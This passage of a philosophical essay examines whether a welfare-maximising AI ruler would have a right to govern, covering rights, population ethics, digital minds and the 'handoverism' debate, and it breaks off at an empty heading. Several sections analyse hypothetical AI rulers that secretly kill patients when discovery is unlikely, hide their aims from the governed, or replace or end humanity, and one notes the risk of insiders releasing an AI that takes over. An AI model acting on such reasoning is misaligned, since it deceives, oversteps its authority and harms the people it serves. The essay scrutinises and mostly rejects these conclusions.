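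A Bentham machine avoids the circle because it gives the rights no weight. Suppose Lewd's utilities are 10 if Prude reads the book, 4 if Lewd reads it himself and 0 if nobody does. Prude's utilities for the same outcomes are 5, 0 and 10. The totals are 15, 4 and 10, so the machine makes Prude read it. A prioritarian sum, which gives extra weight to the worse off, cannot guarantee the rights either, because it also favours any option that everyone prefers.

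A utilitarian can fairly ask what the rights protect here, since if both men exercise them, Lewd reads the book, though both would have preferred that Prude read it. They could get that result by agreeing that Prude will read it if Lewd does not, but they would then have chosen it freely, which is different from being ordered to do it by the machine. Sen answers that a unanimous preference may deserve less respect when part of it is a wish to control what someone else reads.

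### Rules as a means to welfare

Many utilitarians accept that people need rights and argue that rights are the best way to promote welfare. Harsanyi defended rule utilitarianism, in which the rules are chosen on the assumption that every utilitarian will follow them.

Following a common rule can help people coordinate. Suppose 1,000 people support a measure, 800 will vote against it, and voting is slightly inconvenient. If every supporter judges each act by its own results, most will stay at home because one vote is very unlikely to decide the matter. The measure will then fail. If they follow the best common rule, they will all vote and it will pass.

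Rules also affect what people expect. A government that reconsiders each repayment may find no lenders, and nobody could rely on promises that lapsed whenever breaking them did slightly more good. Similarly, a country that banned a religion whenever it calculated that a ban would raise total welfare would leave every minority insecure, so a firm right to worship might produce more welfare over time.

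Hare reached a similar conclusion by separating two levels of moral thinking. At the everyday level, we follow simple principles that we learned as children and are strongly averse to breaking. At the critical level, we work out which principles would do the most good, and what to do when they conflict. Hare imagined an archangel who knew all the facts and could think critically about every case. It would still teach its human children simple principles, because humans have too little time and information to calculate each time and easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is right.

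These arguments explain why a society would want rights, but not why it should respect them every time. According to Mintoff, in *Can utilitarianism justify legal rights with moral force?*, the philosopher David Lyons argued that welfare may justify creating an institution that grants rights, but not every act that conforms to it. If an official knows that breaking a rule this once would do more good, the benefits of having the rule do not obviously give her a reason to follow it.

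### How much trust the intuitions deserve

Utilitarians can also question the judgements that these objections rely on. Hare thought our moral feelings had developed to deal with ordinary cases, and were no guide to far-fetched ones about fanatics with superhuman desires. Harsanyi noted that people raised in slave-holding or caste societies usually felt just as certain that slavery or caste was right. We now think they were wrong, so our own certainty is weak evidence that we are right.

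Our difficulty with large numbers is a good reason to distrust our reaction to Jones and the football match, but it does not explain our reaction to the ban. Suppose ten villagers would each gain 6 units from tormenting an eleventh, who would lose 50. The gains outweigh the loss by 60 to 50. Everyone can grasp the number ten, yet most people would condemn the torment as firmly as they would the ban.

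Harsanyi's history also helps utilitarians only a little. Many of the intuitions he mentions let powerful people use weaker ones, while the intuition against the ban protects people from being used. Utilitarianism also relies on an intuition, that everyone's welfare matters equally. Harsanyi conceded that reason alone cannot prove this to someone who does not already care about other people. If we must rely on some moral convictions, it is not clear why this one should always override the conviction that nobody should suffer for a crowd's amusement.

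Hare also had a practical reason to set fantastic cases aside, because ordinary people will hardly ever meet them. This is less reassuring when the ruler is a maximiser, since a machine that compares millions of policies will find any unusual cases in which violating a right raises the total.

### A ruler that can keep secrets

Suppose five hospital patients need organs, and the machine could arrange for a healthy sixth patient to die during a routine operation. If each life is worth 40 units of welfare, this would save 200 units and lose 40, a net gain of 160. If the public found out, 100,000 people would put off going to hospital and lose an average of 0.01 units each, a total loss of 1,000. A machine that judges each act by its results will kill the patient if the chance of discovery is below 160 ÷ 1,000, or 16%. If the machine also writes the medical records, it may be able to keep the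 chance of discovery well below 16%.

Such a ruler has little reason to follow a rule for the sake of coordination, since it makes all the decisions itself. People's expectations give it a reason to follow one only if people know what it does. The best public rule may be never to kill patients, but a rule of never killing them except when nobody will find out would produce higher total welfare if the exception stayed secret.

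Harsanyi ruled out secret exceptions by assuming that everyone knows the rules, because anyone could in principle work out which ones are best. Similarly, if people know that a Bentham machine maximises welfare, they can work out that it would kill patients whenever it could hide the fact. They might then avoid hospitals even if it had never killed anyone. The machine could prevent this by letting people inspect its decisions and binding itself not to kill patients. Harsanyi's defence of rules would then hold even if the machine predicted perfectly, because the rules' benefit comes from people's justified trust.

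An AI that maximises welfare could also hide its aim from the people it governs. Sen and Williams use "Government House utilitarianism" for a society in which a utilitarian elite rules a majority that does not share its beliefs. They think few utilitarians would welcome this, but maximising total welfare does not rule it out. The AI would be open about its aim only if it calculated that openness would increase total welfare, so builders who wanted openness would have to require it separately.

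Hare's defence is weaker if the machine can predict accurately. He recommended simple principles because humans lack time, information and self-control, and a machine that lacked none of these would be his archangel. It might teach people to respect rights, but it would not need to follow the same principles itself. No model of society comes close to perfect accuracy, so real machines would still have Hare's reason for sticking to rules. But that reason would weaken as their forecasts improved, making the patient on the operating table less safe.

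## Whose welfare counts, and how many lives there should be

A machine that ruled the world could not take its population as given, as a county choosing a hospital site can, because its policies on housing, schools and taxes would affect how many children people have. It would also have to decide whether to count the welfare of animals and conscious computers. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, observes that people usually avoid such questions by leaving births to private individuals and treating the number of humans as fixed. A welfare-maximising machine would leave births to parents only if it calculated that this gave the highest total welfare.

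### One person or twenty-five

Suppose the AI divides 100 units of resources equally among N people, and can choose N. Each person's welfare is √(100/N) − 1. A person therefore needs one unit for a life that is neither good nor bad for her, and each further unit helps less than the last.

| Number of people | Utility of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 16 |
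| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A population of 25 people is best on the total view, which ranks populations by the sum of their welfare. The average view ranks them by welfare per head, which makes a single person with a utility of 9 the best population.

If the resources grew from 100 units to a million, the best outcome on the total view would be 250,000 people, each still with a utility of 1. However rich this society became, the machine would use all the new wealth to add people rather than improve lives.

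The best number of people also depends on where we put zero on the utility scale, which did not matter while the population was fixed. If we add 0.5 to everyone's utility, so that a life becomes worth living at a quarter of a unit of resources, the total is highest with 100 people instead of 25. Researchers who ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 have no agreed way to tell which point marks a life that is neither good nor bad.

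Parfit gave the best-known objection to the total view in 1984. Ten billion people whose lives go extremely well, each with a utility of 100, have a total utility of one trillion. A population of more than ten trillion people, each with a utility of 0.1, has a higher total and so is better on the total view, though their lives are barely worth living. The same is true of any happy population, however large, if enough people have lives barely worth living in the alternative. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Some utilitarians accept it and say it seems repugnant only because nobody can picture ten trillion people, or because we forget that a life barely worth living is still good for the person who has it.

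Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply both views to a powerful AI that has taken over the world's decisions. An AI with a "Benthamite" objective multiplies utility by the number of people, while one with a "Millian" objective ignores the number. Both give less weight to later years and allow for the chance that humanity has died out by then. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the Benthamite AI would bring about the repugnant conclusion, with a "maximally large population" of people whose lives are barely worth living. The Millian AI would prefer to keep numbers low, which they say could mean anything from birth control to killing.

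These remarks are informal and are not results of the model, in which the population grows at a fixed rate. The remark about the Benthamite AI needs qualifying, because when resources are limited, how close such an AI comes to creating lives barely worth living depends on how quickly welfare rises with resources. In the example, the largest population whose lives are not bad is 100, but its total welfare is zero. A total utilitarian AI would stop at 25, where each person has four times the resources of someone whose life is neutral.

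Whether an AI that maximises average welfare has a reason to kill people depends on how it takes the average. Growiec and Prettner's Millian AI averages over the people alive at each moment, so it can raise the average by killing someone whose welfare is below it. If it averaged the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, killing a woman at 40 who would have lived happily to 80 would usually lower the average. The AI would still have a reason to prevent the birth of anyone who would be less happy than average.

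A designer could also choose something in between. Growiec and Prettner give a formula that raises the number of people to a power from 0 (Millian) to 1 (Benthamite). With a power of ¾, the best population in the example is about 11 people with a utility of 2 each. Somebody has to choose the power, and Growiec and Prettner point out that any choice will differ from what some people want. They think even an AI that cared about human welfare could for this reason produce bad outcomes for many people.

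### A theorem about populations

Perhaps some cleverer ranking avoids these results. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems that limit how far this can go. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives the simplest. It says that no complete and consistent ranking of populations can meet all of these conditions, other things being equal:

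- **Quality.** At least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Inequality aversion.** Take any high, middle and low levels of welfare, and any group at the high level. For some larger group at the low level, it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups were at the middle level.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
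- **Dominance addition.** Adding people with positive welfare, while making everyone else better off, does not make a population worse.

The proof compares four populations:

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 |
| B | The same 1,000 people at 101, and 999,000 others at 1 |
| C | 1,000,000 people at 2 |
| D | 1,000,000 people at 3 |

B is at least as good as A, by dominance addition. C is at least as good as B, by inequality aversion. (If a group of 999,000 is not large enough for this, we can use a larger one.) D is better than C, by egalitarian dominance. So D is better than A. But 3 is a very low level of welfare, so if A is the population that the quality condition refers to, A is at least as good as D, which is a contradiction.

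The total view avoids the conflict by rejecting the quality condition, and the average view does so by rejecting dominance addition, because the average falls from 100 in A to 1.1 in B. But suppose 100 people have a utility of 10, and we must add either one person who is tortured, with a utility of −20, or 100 people with a utility of 8. The tortured person brings the average down to 9.7 and the happy people bring it down to 9, so on the average view we should add the tortured person. In another theorem, published in 2000, Arrhenius showed that every complete ranking leads to at least one of six unwelcome results, including this "sadistic conclusion" and the repugnant conclusion.

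### Eckersley's case for an uncertain machine

Eckersley thinks these theorems are a reason not to give a utility function to an AI that will make high-stakes decisions about human lives. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so it must break at least one condition that most people find compelling. People disagree about which condition to give up, and he thinks it would be irresponsible for designers to pick one for everybody.

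He considers several ways to avoid the theorems. The AI could learn its objective from human feedback, but if it learns a complete ranking, the theorems apply to that ranking too. Designers could combine total and average welfare in one score, but the balance between them would shift as the population grew. If the two counted equally today, the total would count a thousand times as much as the average once the population had grown a thousandfold.

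Eckersley proposes letting the machine be uncertain. It could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or assign a probability of, say, 70% to one being better than the other. He proves that escaping a circle like the one above requires leaving at least two comparisons open. If the machine left only A and D unranked, the other three comparisons would still imply that D is better.

In the example with 100 units of resources, a machine that was unsure whether to maximise total or average welfare could still rule out every population above 25, because both scores fall as the population grows past that point. It could not choose among populations from one to 25. Its partial answer would be useful as advice, but a ruler has to decide what to do, and Eckersley calls this the largest difficulty with his proposal. The machine might ask a human, look for a clearly better option, choose at random or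 do nothing, and he admits that none is ideal.

Another problem with using probabilities is that a weighted mixture of two objectives can be just another fixed objective. Suppose a machine assigns 99% probability to the average view and 1% to the total view, then maximises its expected score when choosing between ten billion people with welfare of 100 each and twenty trillion people with 0.1 each. The average view favours the smaller population by about 100 points, while the total view favours the larger one by a trillion. Even at a 1% weight, a trillion points count as ten billion, so the machine chooses the larger population despite assigning 99% probability to the view that opposes it. Eckersley's uncertainty protects people only if the machine handles it another way, for instance by giving each view a share of the resources.

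A utilitarian can also answer that the repugnant conclusion is true, as the American philosopher Michael Huemer has argued. If it is, then implying it is not a flaw in a fixed function. But Eckersley's point is about what designers may impose on people who disagree, and he could be right about that even if Huemer is right about populations.

### Arguments for replacing humanity

A ruler that controls the size of the population could reduce it to zero, and philosophers have described benevolent rulers who would. The earliest of these arguments is by the British philosopher R. N. Smart, who in 1958 attacked negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering and that pleasure does not count. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. The argument runs as follows:

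1. We ought to do whatever leaves the least suffering.
2. Any future with people in it contains some suffering.
3. If the ruler uses the weapon, there will be none.
4. So the ruler ought to use it.

Smart called such a ruler a "benevolent world-exploder", and thought the conclusion refuted the first premise. A Bentham machine would also reject that premise, because it counts pleasure as well as pain. But it would reach the same conclusion if it estimated that the total welfare of all future lives would be negative, and that estimate might depend on how it assessed the lives of wild animals.

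In 2017 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger described an AI that comes to oppose all future births. He presented this as a thought experiment, not a forecast. His argument is roughly this:

1. The AI understands ethics better than we do, and shares our concern for others.
2. Preventing suffering matters more than creating pleasure.
3. Beings like us suffer more than we enjoy ourselves.
4. Nobody suffers from never having existed.
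5. We fail to see this because evolution has given us a strong bias in favour of existing.
6. So the AI, out of compassion, would bring our species to an end.

A total utilitarian can deny the second premise. Most people would deny the third, since they say they are glad to be alive. The fifth premise is meant to explain that testimony away. It may be partly true, because evolution probably would favour creatures that cling to life. But it should worry anyone thinking of building such a machine, because a machine that dismissed everything people said in favour of their own lives would discard most of the evidence on whether those lives are good.

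The argument that applies most directly to a Bentham machine doesn't need a gloomy view of human life:

1. Only total welfare matters, whoever has it.
2. Digital minds could have welfare.
3. They could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources.
4. Resources are limited, so whatever humans use is unavailable to digital minds.
5. The machine could replace humans at a cost smaller than the gain.
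6. So it ought to turn all resources into the most efficient pleasure, and keep humans only while they are useful.

Suppose a digital mind is a hundred times as efficient as a human, so that it gets √(100c) − 1 units of welfare from c units of resources. The highest total welfare from 100 units of resources is then 2,500, reached with 2,500 digital minds that each have a utility of 1. The highest total with humans is 25. In the earlier case of two people, the less efficient person kept a small share because each extra unit did the other less good than the one before. Here the AI can keep creating new minds that each gain as much as the last, so it has no reason to leave humans anything. The average view would also leave humans with nothing, since one digital mind with all 100 units would have a utility of 99.

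The second premise is the most uncertain, because nobody knows whether a computer can be conscious. Even so, with these figures, a machine that maximises expected welfare would replace the humans if it put the chance that digital minds have welfare above 1%. The fifth premise is also doubtful while people can resist, but it would be easier to meet if the machine only encouraged them to have fewer children.

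### Digital minds that gain more from resources

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) makes the most detailed case for the third premise. It uses "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and lists nine ways in which digital minds might become one. Some of these ways apply under almost any theory of welfare. Software is quick to copy, so a small digital population could soon outnumber humans. Digital minds might also cost less to keep alive, since they would not need food or medicine. And if they thought a thousand times faster than we do, they could have a thousand years of experience in one calendar year.

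Other ways depend on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, engineers might remove the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures, and create more intense pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few moments in a fire, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much. A designer would not have to copy that imbalance. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, engineers could build a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. Many theorists would not count such a trivial preference, but Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could also satisfy weightier ones with few resources, such as preferences for friendship and knowledge in a virtual world.

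We might try to avoid the problem by never creating such minds. One justification would be a person-affecting view, on which we ought to make people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version would also give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. The view also stops helping once the digital minds exist, because their happiness then counts too. Shulman and Bostrom write that, from a "simple utilitarian perspective", we would then have to hand over all resources to the digital minds and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful.

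They do not recommend this, and they note that ordinary political principles also cause trouble. If every digital mind were entitled to the same basic income as a human, and digital minds multiplied fast enough, the payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. If all digital minds had votes, they could outvote humans on who owns what.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise. Compare three ways of dividing future resources:

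| Policy | Digital minds | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| C | 99.99% | 0.01% |

For a total utilitarian, giving digital minds 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01% is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" estimates that for ordinary humans this split may be over 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds could make the world enormously richer. If total wealth rose a millionfold, for example, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times everything humans own today. So it seems sensible for both sides to give up some chance of getting everything in return for a better chance of this split. This would also hedge against either side being wrong about ethics.

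This is a strong argument for people who are unsure about ethics or might lose a conflict. It would not persuade a Bentham machine that is certain of its objective and already in control, because B still scores 0.01% more than C. Humans would have to settle the division before they gave up power, and then make it last. Shulman and Bostrom regard this as the greater challenge. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, though they worry that it may be wrong to design someone's wishes so that she will consent. They also defend limits on copying digital minds, arguing that we would restrict human reproduction too if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

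### Insects and pigs

The same arithmetic applies to small minds that already exist. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) discusses what utilitarianism implies for insects, microbes and AI systems. This September, Matthew Adelstein caused an uproar by arguing that insects, in aggregate, matter more than people.

In *Irrational Rationalists*, Briggs quotes one of Adelstein's arguments, which is based on evolution. We descend from creatures much like insects, and probably no generation mattered more than 100 times as much as the one before. If there were 100 billion generations, a human can matter at most 100^(100 billion) times as much as an insect. That limit is finite, so some number of insects matters more than one human. Adelstein concedes that the argument doesn't show how many. The limit has about 200 billion digits, far too large to show that all the insects alive today matter more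 than one human. His premise also fails if consciousness began at some point, because the first creature that could feel anything would have mattered infinitely more than its parents, which could feel nothing.

A direct calculation is more troubling. By a common estimate there are about ten quintillion insects, or over a billion for each human. Beijer (2026), in *On insect death and the crisis of post-literacy*, criticises Adelstein for putting the chance that insects feel pain at over 50% without engaging with the research. Suppose the chance is 50%. Insects then have more expected welfare at stake than humans if an insect that can feel has more than about one 600-millionth as much at stake as a human. Nobody can measure whether it does. The machine would also need to know whether insects' lives are good or bad overall, because it would have reason to create more insects if their lives are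 good and to eliminate them if their lives are bad.

Smith thinks the difficulty lies in comparing minds at all. After a serious depression, he would shout as if angry while feeling calm, and he concluded that behaviour can be a poor guide to experience. He asks whether a caged pig suffers half as much as a human would, or a tenth, or 0.01%, and says he has never seen a credible scientific study that would let him answer.

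How intensely pigs feel could decide a policy. Suppose a country keeps 50 million pigs in crates, and each would lose 10 units of welfare a year if it felt what a human would feel there. Cheap pork gives 300 million people 0.1 units each, a total of 30 million. If pigs feel a tenth as intensely as humans, they lose 50 million units and the AI bans the crates. If they feel only 0.01% as intensely, they lose 50,000 units and the AI allows the crates. The pigs' loss outweighs the human gain at any intensity above 6%.

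In *Ethics and Insecticide*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that if animal suffering matters then insect suffering does too, which would make driving a car or building a house monstrous. He considers that absurd, so he rejects the idea that animal suffering is morally important. But it is possible to give insects some weight without letting them outweigh everyone else. According to *Caring about bugs isn't weird*, most entomologists would rather kill fewer insects, and kill them less unpleasantly, though they still think it right to study insects and control their numbers. They think of this as ordinary humaneness, not utilitarianism. A Bentham machine could not hold this moderate view, because it would have to multiply whatever weight it gave one insect by ten quintillion.

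Some people who accept the multiplication still ask for very little. *Humane Pesticides Are Massively Morally Urgent* says insects probably experience most of the world's expected happiness and misery, but it explicitly sets such radical views aside and argues for a moderate thesis. An adviser could make a similar case and leave people to decide.

### The dispute about AI companies

The argument over digital minds became a public quarrel in September 2026, when AI Frontiers published *Suicidal Compassion*. The essay is largely right about the theory. Anyone who holds the total view and thinks digital minds could produce welfare much more efficiently has a reason to prefer a future without humans. Shulman and Bostrom had made the same point six years earlier.

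The essay dismisses their compromise as a terrarium for humans and claims that utilitarians forced to choose would almost certainly choose the AIs. This follows for someone who is certain of the total view, but not for someone who supports the compromise because she thinks the total view may be false. Her doubt also gives her a reason to protect humans in the forced choice.

The essay recommends replacing utilitarianism with "Eigenism", the view that we should care about others according to how closely we are connected to them. This fits the way parents treat their children, and it would protect humans from distant digital minds. But Shulman and Bostrom had already noticed a weakness in appeals to social ties, which is that people may come to be closer to AI assistants and AI colleagues than to human strangers on the other side of the world. A world ruler applying Eigenism would also have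 to decide whose connections should count.

The essay cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, in its claims about the staff of AI companies. Critch thinks about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because they believe it will be fitter to survive. But someone can think AI morally superior without being a utilitarian.

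*Suicidal Compassion* cites personal ties, such as marriages and a shared house, to effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. William MacAskill, who co-founded the movement, told Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* that people sometimes confuse its basic ideas with utilitarianism, which is more controversial. He has an interest in separating the two, but they do differ, because a person can want her donations to do as much good as possible without thinking that only total welfare matters. *Suicidal Compassion* also concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction.

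The essay replies that they could still be dangerous. It suggests that if the public voted to keep humans in control, utilitarians who thought the loss to future AIs too great might release an AI that could take over. A convinced total utilitarian might be tempted to do so. The essay argues that the American public should view the theory's influence in the industry as "a severe insider threat", but it gives no example of an employee who has planned or defended such a release.

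## Would a correct calculation give a right to rule?

Suppose now that the valley is the better site for the county's hospital, that nothing but total welfare matters, and that the machine has added everyone's welfare correctly. Many of the town's 80,000 residents still refuse to pay for a hospital they did not want. If the machine had a right to rule, it would be entitled to make them pay, and they would have a duty to obey even though they disagreed. According to the fifth premise, the machine has this right because it is correct.

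Even a utilitarian should hesitate over that premise, because on her view the machine should rule only if its ruling does the most good. Suppose the county council is equally likely to choose the town or the valley if the machine doesn't intervene. The expected total is then 210,000, halfway between the totals for the two sites. If the machine gives the order, the total is 220,000. But if each town resident loses 0.2 units from being overruled by a computer, the total falls by 16,000 to 204,000, so the machine should let the council decide. A more plausible premise is that a machine has a right to rule whenever people would be better off under it, counting everything they would lose by being ruled.

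### Utilitarian officials

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995) that utilitarianism suits public officials better than private individuals. A father who gives a stranger's welfare the same weight as his daughter's seems cold. But a housing officer who gives her own daughter the best flat is corrupt, and we want her to be as impartial as utilitarianism demands.

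Goodin added that officials mostly know averages and totals, while private individuals know the details of their own lives. Officials therefore have to choose general rules, which makes the theory less frightening. A health minister can't know which healthy patient's organs would save five others, so she can only decide whether surgeons in general may take organs from healthy patients. A rule that let them would terrify everybody.

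This defence works less well for a Bentham machine. A machine that knew every resident's welfare could write a separate rule for each of them, so the better it met the first and third premises, the less Goodin's argument would protect anyone. His argument is also about how officials should decide once they are in office, and it doesn't cover how a machine would come to hold office.

### The case against human government

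In *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, Bartlett (2016) argues that AI should govern because human rulers have too many failings. Most people can keep only five to nine unrelated items in mind, yet a president has to deal with nearly 200 countries. Presidents, unlike school bus drivers, don't have to pass a test. Voters enjoy belonging to a side and watching it fight, and Bartlett thinks the same dispositions lead to wars. Bartlett argues that an AI would have none of these weaknesses. It would also keep what it learned, while each human generation has to start again. For example, a whole network of driverless cars can learn from a single crash.

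Parts of this argument are weak. The limit on memory applies to someone without notes, but governments have archives, ministries and computers. The comparison with cars leaves out the passenger, who chooses the destination. Much of politics is about deciding which goals to pursue, and Bartlett deliberately sets aside the question of what good government is. He also allows that people might instead learn to recognise their limitations and govern themselves well.

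Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a stronger case in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). He defends "handoverism", the view that people should put their own interests first but may serve them best by putting AIs in control. He rejects "successionism", the view that AIs should take over even at humanity's expense. Handoverism requires aligned AIs, which reliably act on the goals people intend. On Alexander's liberal view, the state is a service provider that supplies coordination, public order and redistribution. He argues that we would let robots collect the rubbish if they did it better, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

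He describes five forms that a handover might take, from weakest to strongest:

1. "Kemalist AI". Armies of AI soldiers are loyal to democracy itself, and no president or general can turn them against it. (The name recalls the Turkish officers who saw themselves as guardians of Kemal Atatürk's republic.)
2. "President Claude". A constitutional amendment lets an AI stand for president, and people elect it if they prefer it to the human candidates. Claude is a family of AI models made by the company Anthropic.
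3. "Parliament of Angels". Each citizen has an AI representative that learns her political views, negotiates with everyone else's, and votes as she would if she were better informed and had thousands of hours to spare. She can overrule it and vote herself.
4. "Night Watchman". A separate proposal with a similar name, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, describes a superhuman AI whose only job is to keep world peace.
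5. "God". People satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

Much of the argument depends on the first proposal. Alexander argues that officials who want to be tyrants can't succeed today because they need workers to run the economy and soldiers to obey them. Once AI can replace both, whoever commands the machines could seize power. Sharing command among several officials wouldn't prevent this, because they could seize power together. He considers requiring a majority of voters to approve every military order, but doubts that anyone would implement this. If he is right, refusing to trust machines would not preserve democracy as we know it, and people would have to trust a few humans with an army that never mutinies.

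But these five proposals depend very little on the fifth premise. President Claude would get its authority from an election, and the angels would get theirs from citizens who can overrule them. Only the fifth proposal resembles rule by a Bentham machine, and even there people would have to choose the ruler. The comparison with a service provider also supports giving the machine less power than Alexander's last proposal requires. A town tells its rubbish collectors which streets to clean and can dismiss them, so a machine that provided government on those terms would be a delegated policymaker.

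Albania has come closest to giving an AI public office, at least in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an assistant that already helped people use the government's website, as a minister for public procurement. He said it would make public tenders free of corruption. The decree appointing his cabinet made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", so the title gave the software no legal power. Rama spoke of gradually moving decisions about tenders to Diella, but at the launch his government did not explain who would check its choices. Even if Diella eventually picks the winning bids, that is much narrower than choosing policy, and a company that unfairly loses a contract will still have to hold Rama's government responsible.

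### What makes the machine boss?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund breaks the case for rule by the wise into three claims:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever people think of them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions these are.
3. Those who know better should therefore have authority over the rest.

He is willing to grant the first two but says the third does not follow. His reply to the would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that her patient should stop drinking, but that does not entitle her to lock up his alcohol.

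Estlund requires any justification for power over people to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view. This is a serious obstacle for a Bentham machine, because someone who believes in rights can agree that it judges total welfare better than anyone else and still deny that it has any expertise in justice. Her view is reasonable even if the fourth premise is true and only total welfare matters. The machine's rule over her would therefore depend on a philosophical claim that she has good reasons to doubt.

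A defender of the machine can answer that some reasonable people doubt majority rule too. Estlund responds that giving everyone an equal vote ranks nobody above anyone else, so it needs less justification than rule by experts. He also worries that any group of educated rulers might share undetected biases. A machine might escape the first objection, since obeying it would not place some citizens above others as long as nobody controlled it. It could still share the biases of the people who built and trained it.

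Another answer uses one of Estlund's own examples. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help with the injured. He has never agreed to obey her, but refusing would be wrong, and Estlund thinks that is enough to give her authority. If a machine could end an epidemic by giving similar orders, refusing might be just as wrong. This seems right, but only for similar cases. Everyone on the plane agrees what a rescue is, and the attendant's authority ends when the injured are safe. The example supports emergency powers for a machine whose competence is beyond doubt, but not authority over taxes or schools, where people disagree about what would count as success.

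### Decisions that nobody can follow

The machine might also be too complicated to obey intelligently. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the Irish legal philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms make or tightly constrain public decisions. His argument is roughly this:

1. A public decision is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in the procedure and understand it.
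2. Algorithms increasingly make such decisions in ways that people can neither follow nor influence.
3. So the spread of algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if the decisions improve.

The first premise may be too strong. Few people can follow how a central bank sets interest rates or how a regulator judges a vaccine trial, yet most accept the results. They rely on other experts to check the work and on politicians to answer for it. A machine could meet this weaker requirement for the county's hospital. It could publish the four outcomes and their gains, and state that the town site becomes better if the chance of the bridge rises above one in two. Any resident could then check the arithmetic and dispute the forecast.

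Larger calculations are harder to check. Under the procedure Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe, a machine might need to sample billions of imagined futures to score one action, far more than anyone could read. It could write a summary, but citizens would have to trust that the summary described the real calculation. Human auditors would need such rare skills that they would become the group of wise rulers Estlund warned about. Other AI systems could do the audit, which would help if different people had built them for different purposes, but most citizens would then have to trust the auditors instead of the ruler.

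### Governing ourselves

Many people think that governing ourselves is valuable even when we do it badly. John Stuart Mill, himself a utilitarian, thought that people ruled by even a perfectly good despot would become passive, because nobody thinks hard about matters they can't affect (*Considerations on Representative Government*, 1861). This is still an argument from results, so a Bentham machine could take it into account. If it found that people were becoming passive, it could let them make a few decisions while keeping control over which ones.

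A thought experiment can test whether self-government matters apart from its results. Suppose the machine stages elections in which people campaign, argue and vote, and feel that they are in charge, but it has already fixed the result. They get all the pleasure and mental exercise of democracy, together with the best policies. If this seems wrong, it can't be because anyone's experience is worse. Like a person in Nozick's tank, these voters feel that they are doing something they aren't.

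A supporter of the machine can reply that real voters have hardly more control. In a country of ten million voters, one vote almost never changes the result, so someone who loses her vote loses very little influence over her own life. But the value of a vote may lie in having the same standing as everyone else. Suppose a woman of forty has a brilliant mother who chooses her job, home and friends, and always chooses better than she would. Most of us would think the mother was treating her as a child, however happy the daughter was. A utilitarian has to say that nothing is wrong with the arrangement as long as it makes them happier overall, which seems hard to believe.

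Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, applies a similar thought to Alexander's fifth proposal. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean if people no longer decided their civilisation's direction, or when most of humanity would have consented to this. A world referendum would not fully answer her objection. If 60% of eight billion people voted for the machine, 3.2 billion would not have done so, and within a century almost nobody under its rule would have voted in the referendum. People who don't care whether a ruler resembles them can still object to AI rule because they want to be able to remove whoever governs them. Alexander, by contrast, attributes resistance to AI rule to a nationalist wish to see one's own people on top, and notes that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama were not looking for a president who resembled them.

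The number of people who favour a handover is uncertain. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, so her estimate is an impression, not a survey result.

The heads of AI companies mostly reject the idea in public. In November, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic wanted humanity to surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, answered that people should never "sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He called this the old argument against autocracy and said it applied word for word to government by AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*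 (2026) objects that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build such AI at all, which companies like his have already decided for everyone else.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's answer in full in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) and points out that rejecting a handover is not yet a plan. Except for not building superintelligent AI, every alternative he knows of seems to him either worse or too unstable to last. That is a fair challenge to Amodei, but it does not support the fifth premise. If people handed over power because every other course was more dangerous, they would be acting from necessity, and the AI's correct calculations would not have given it a right to rule.

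### Could it publish its reasons?

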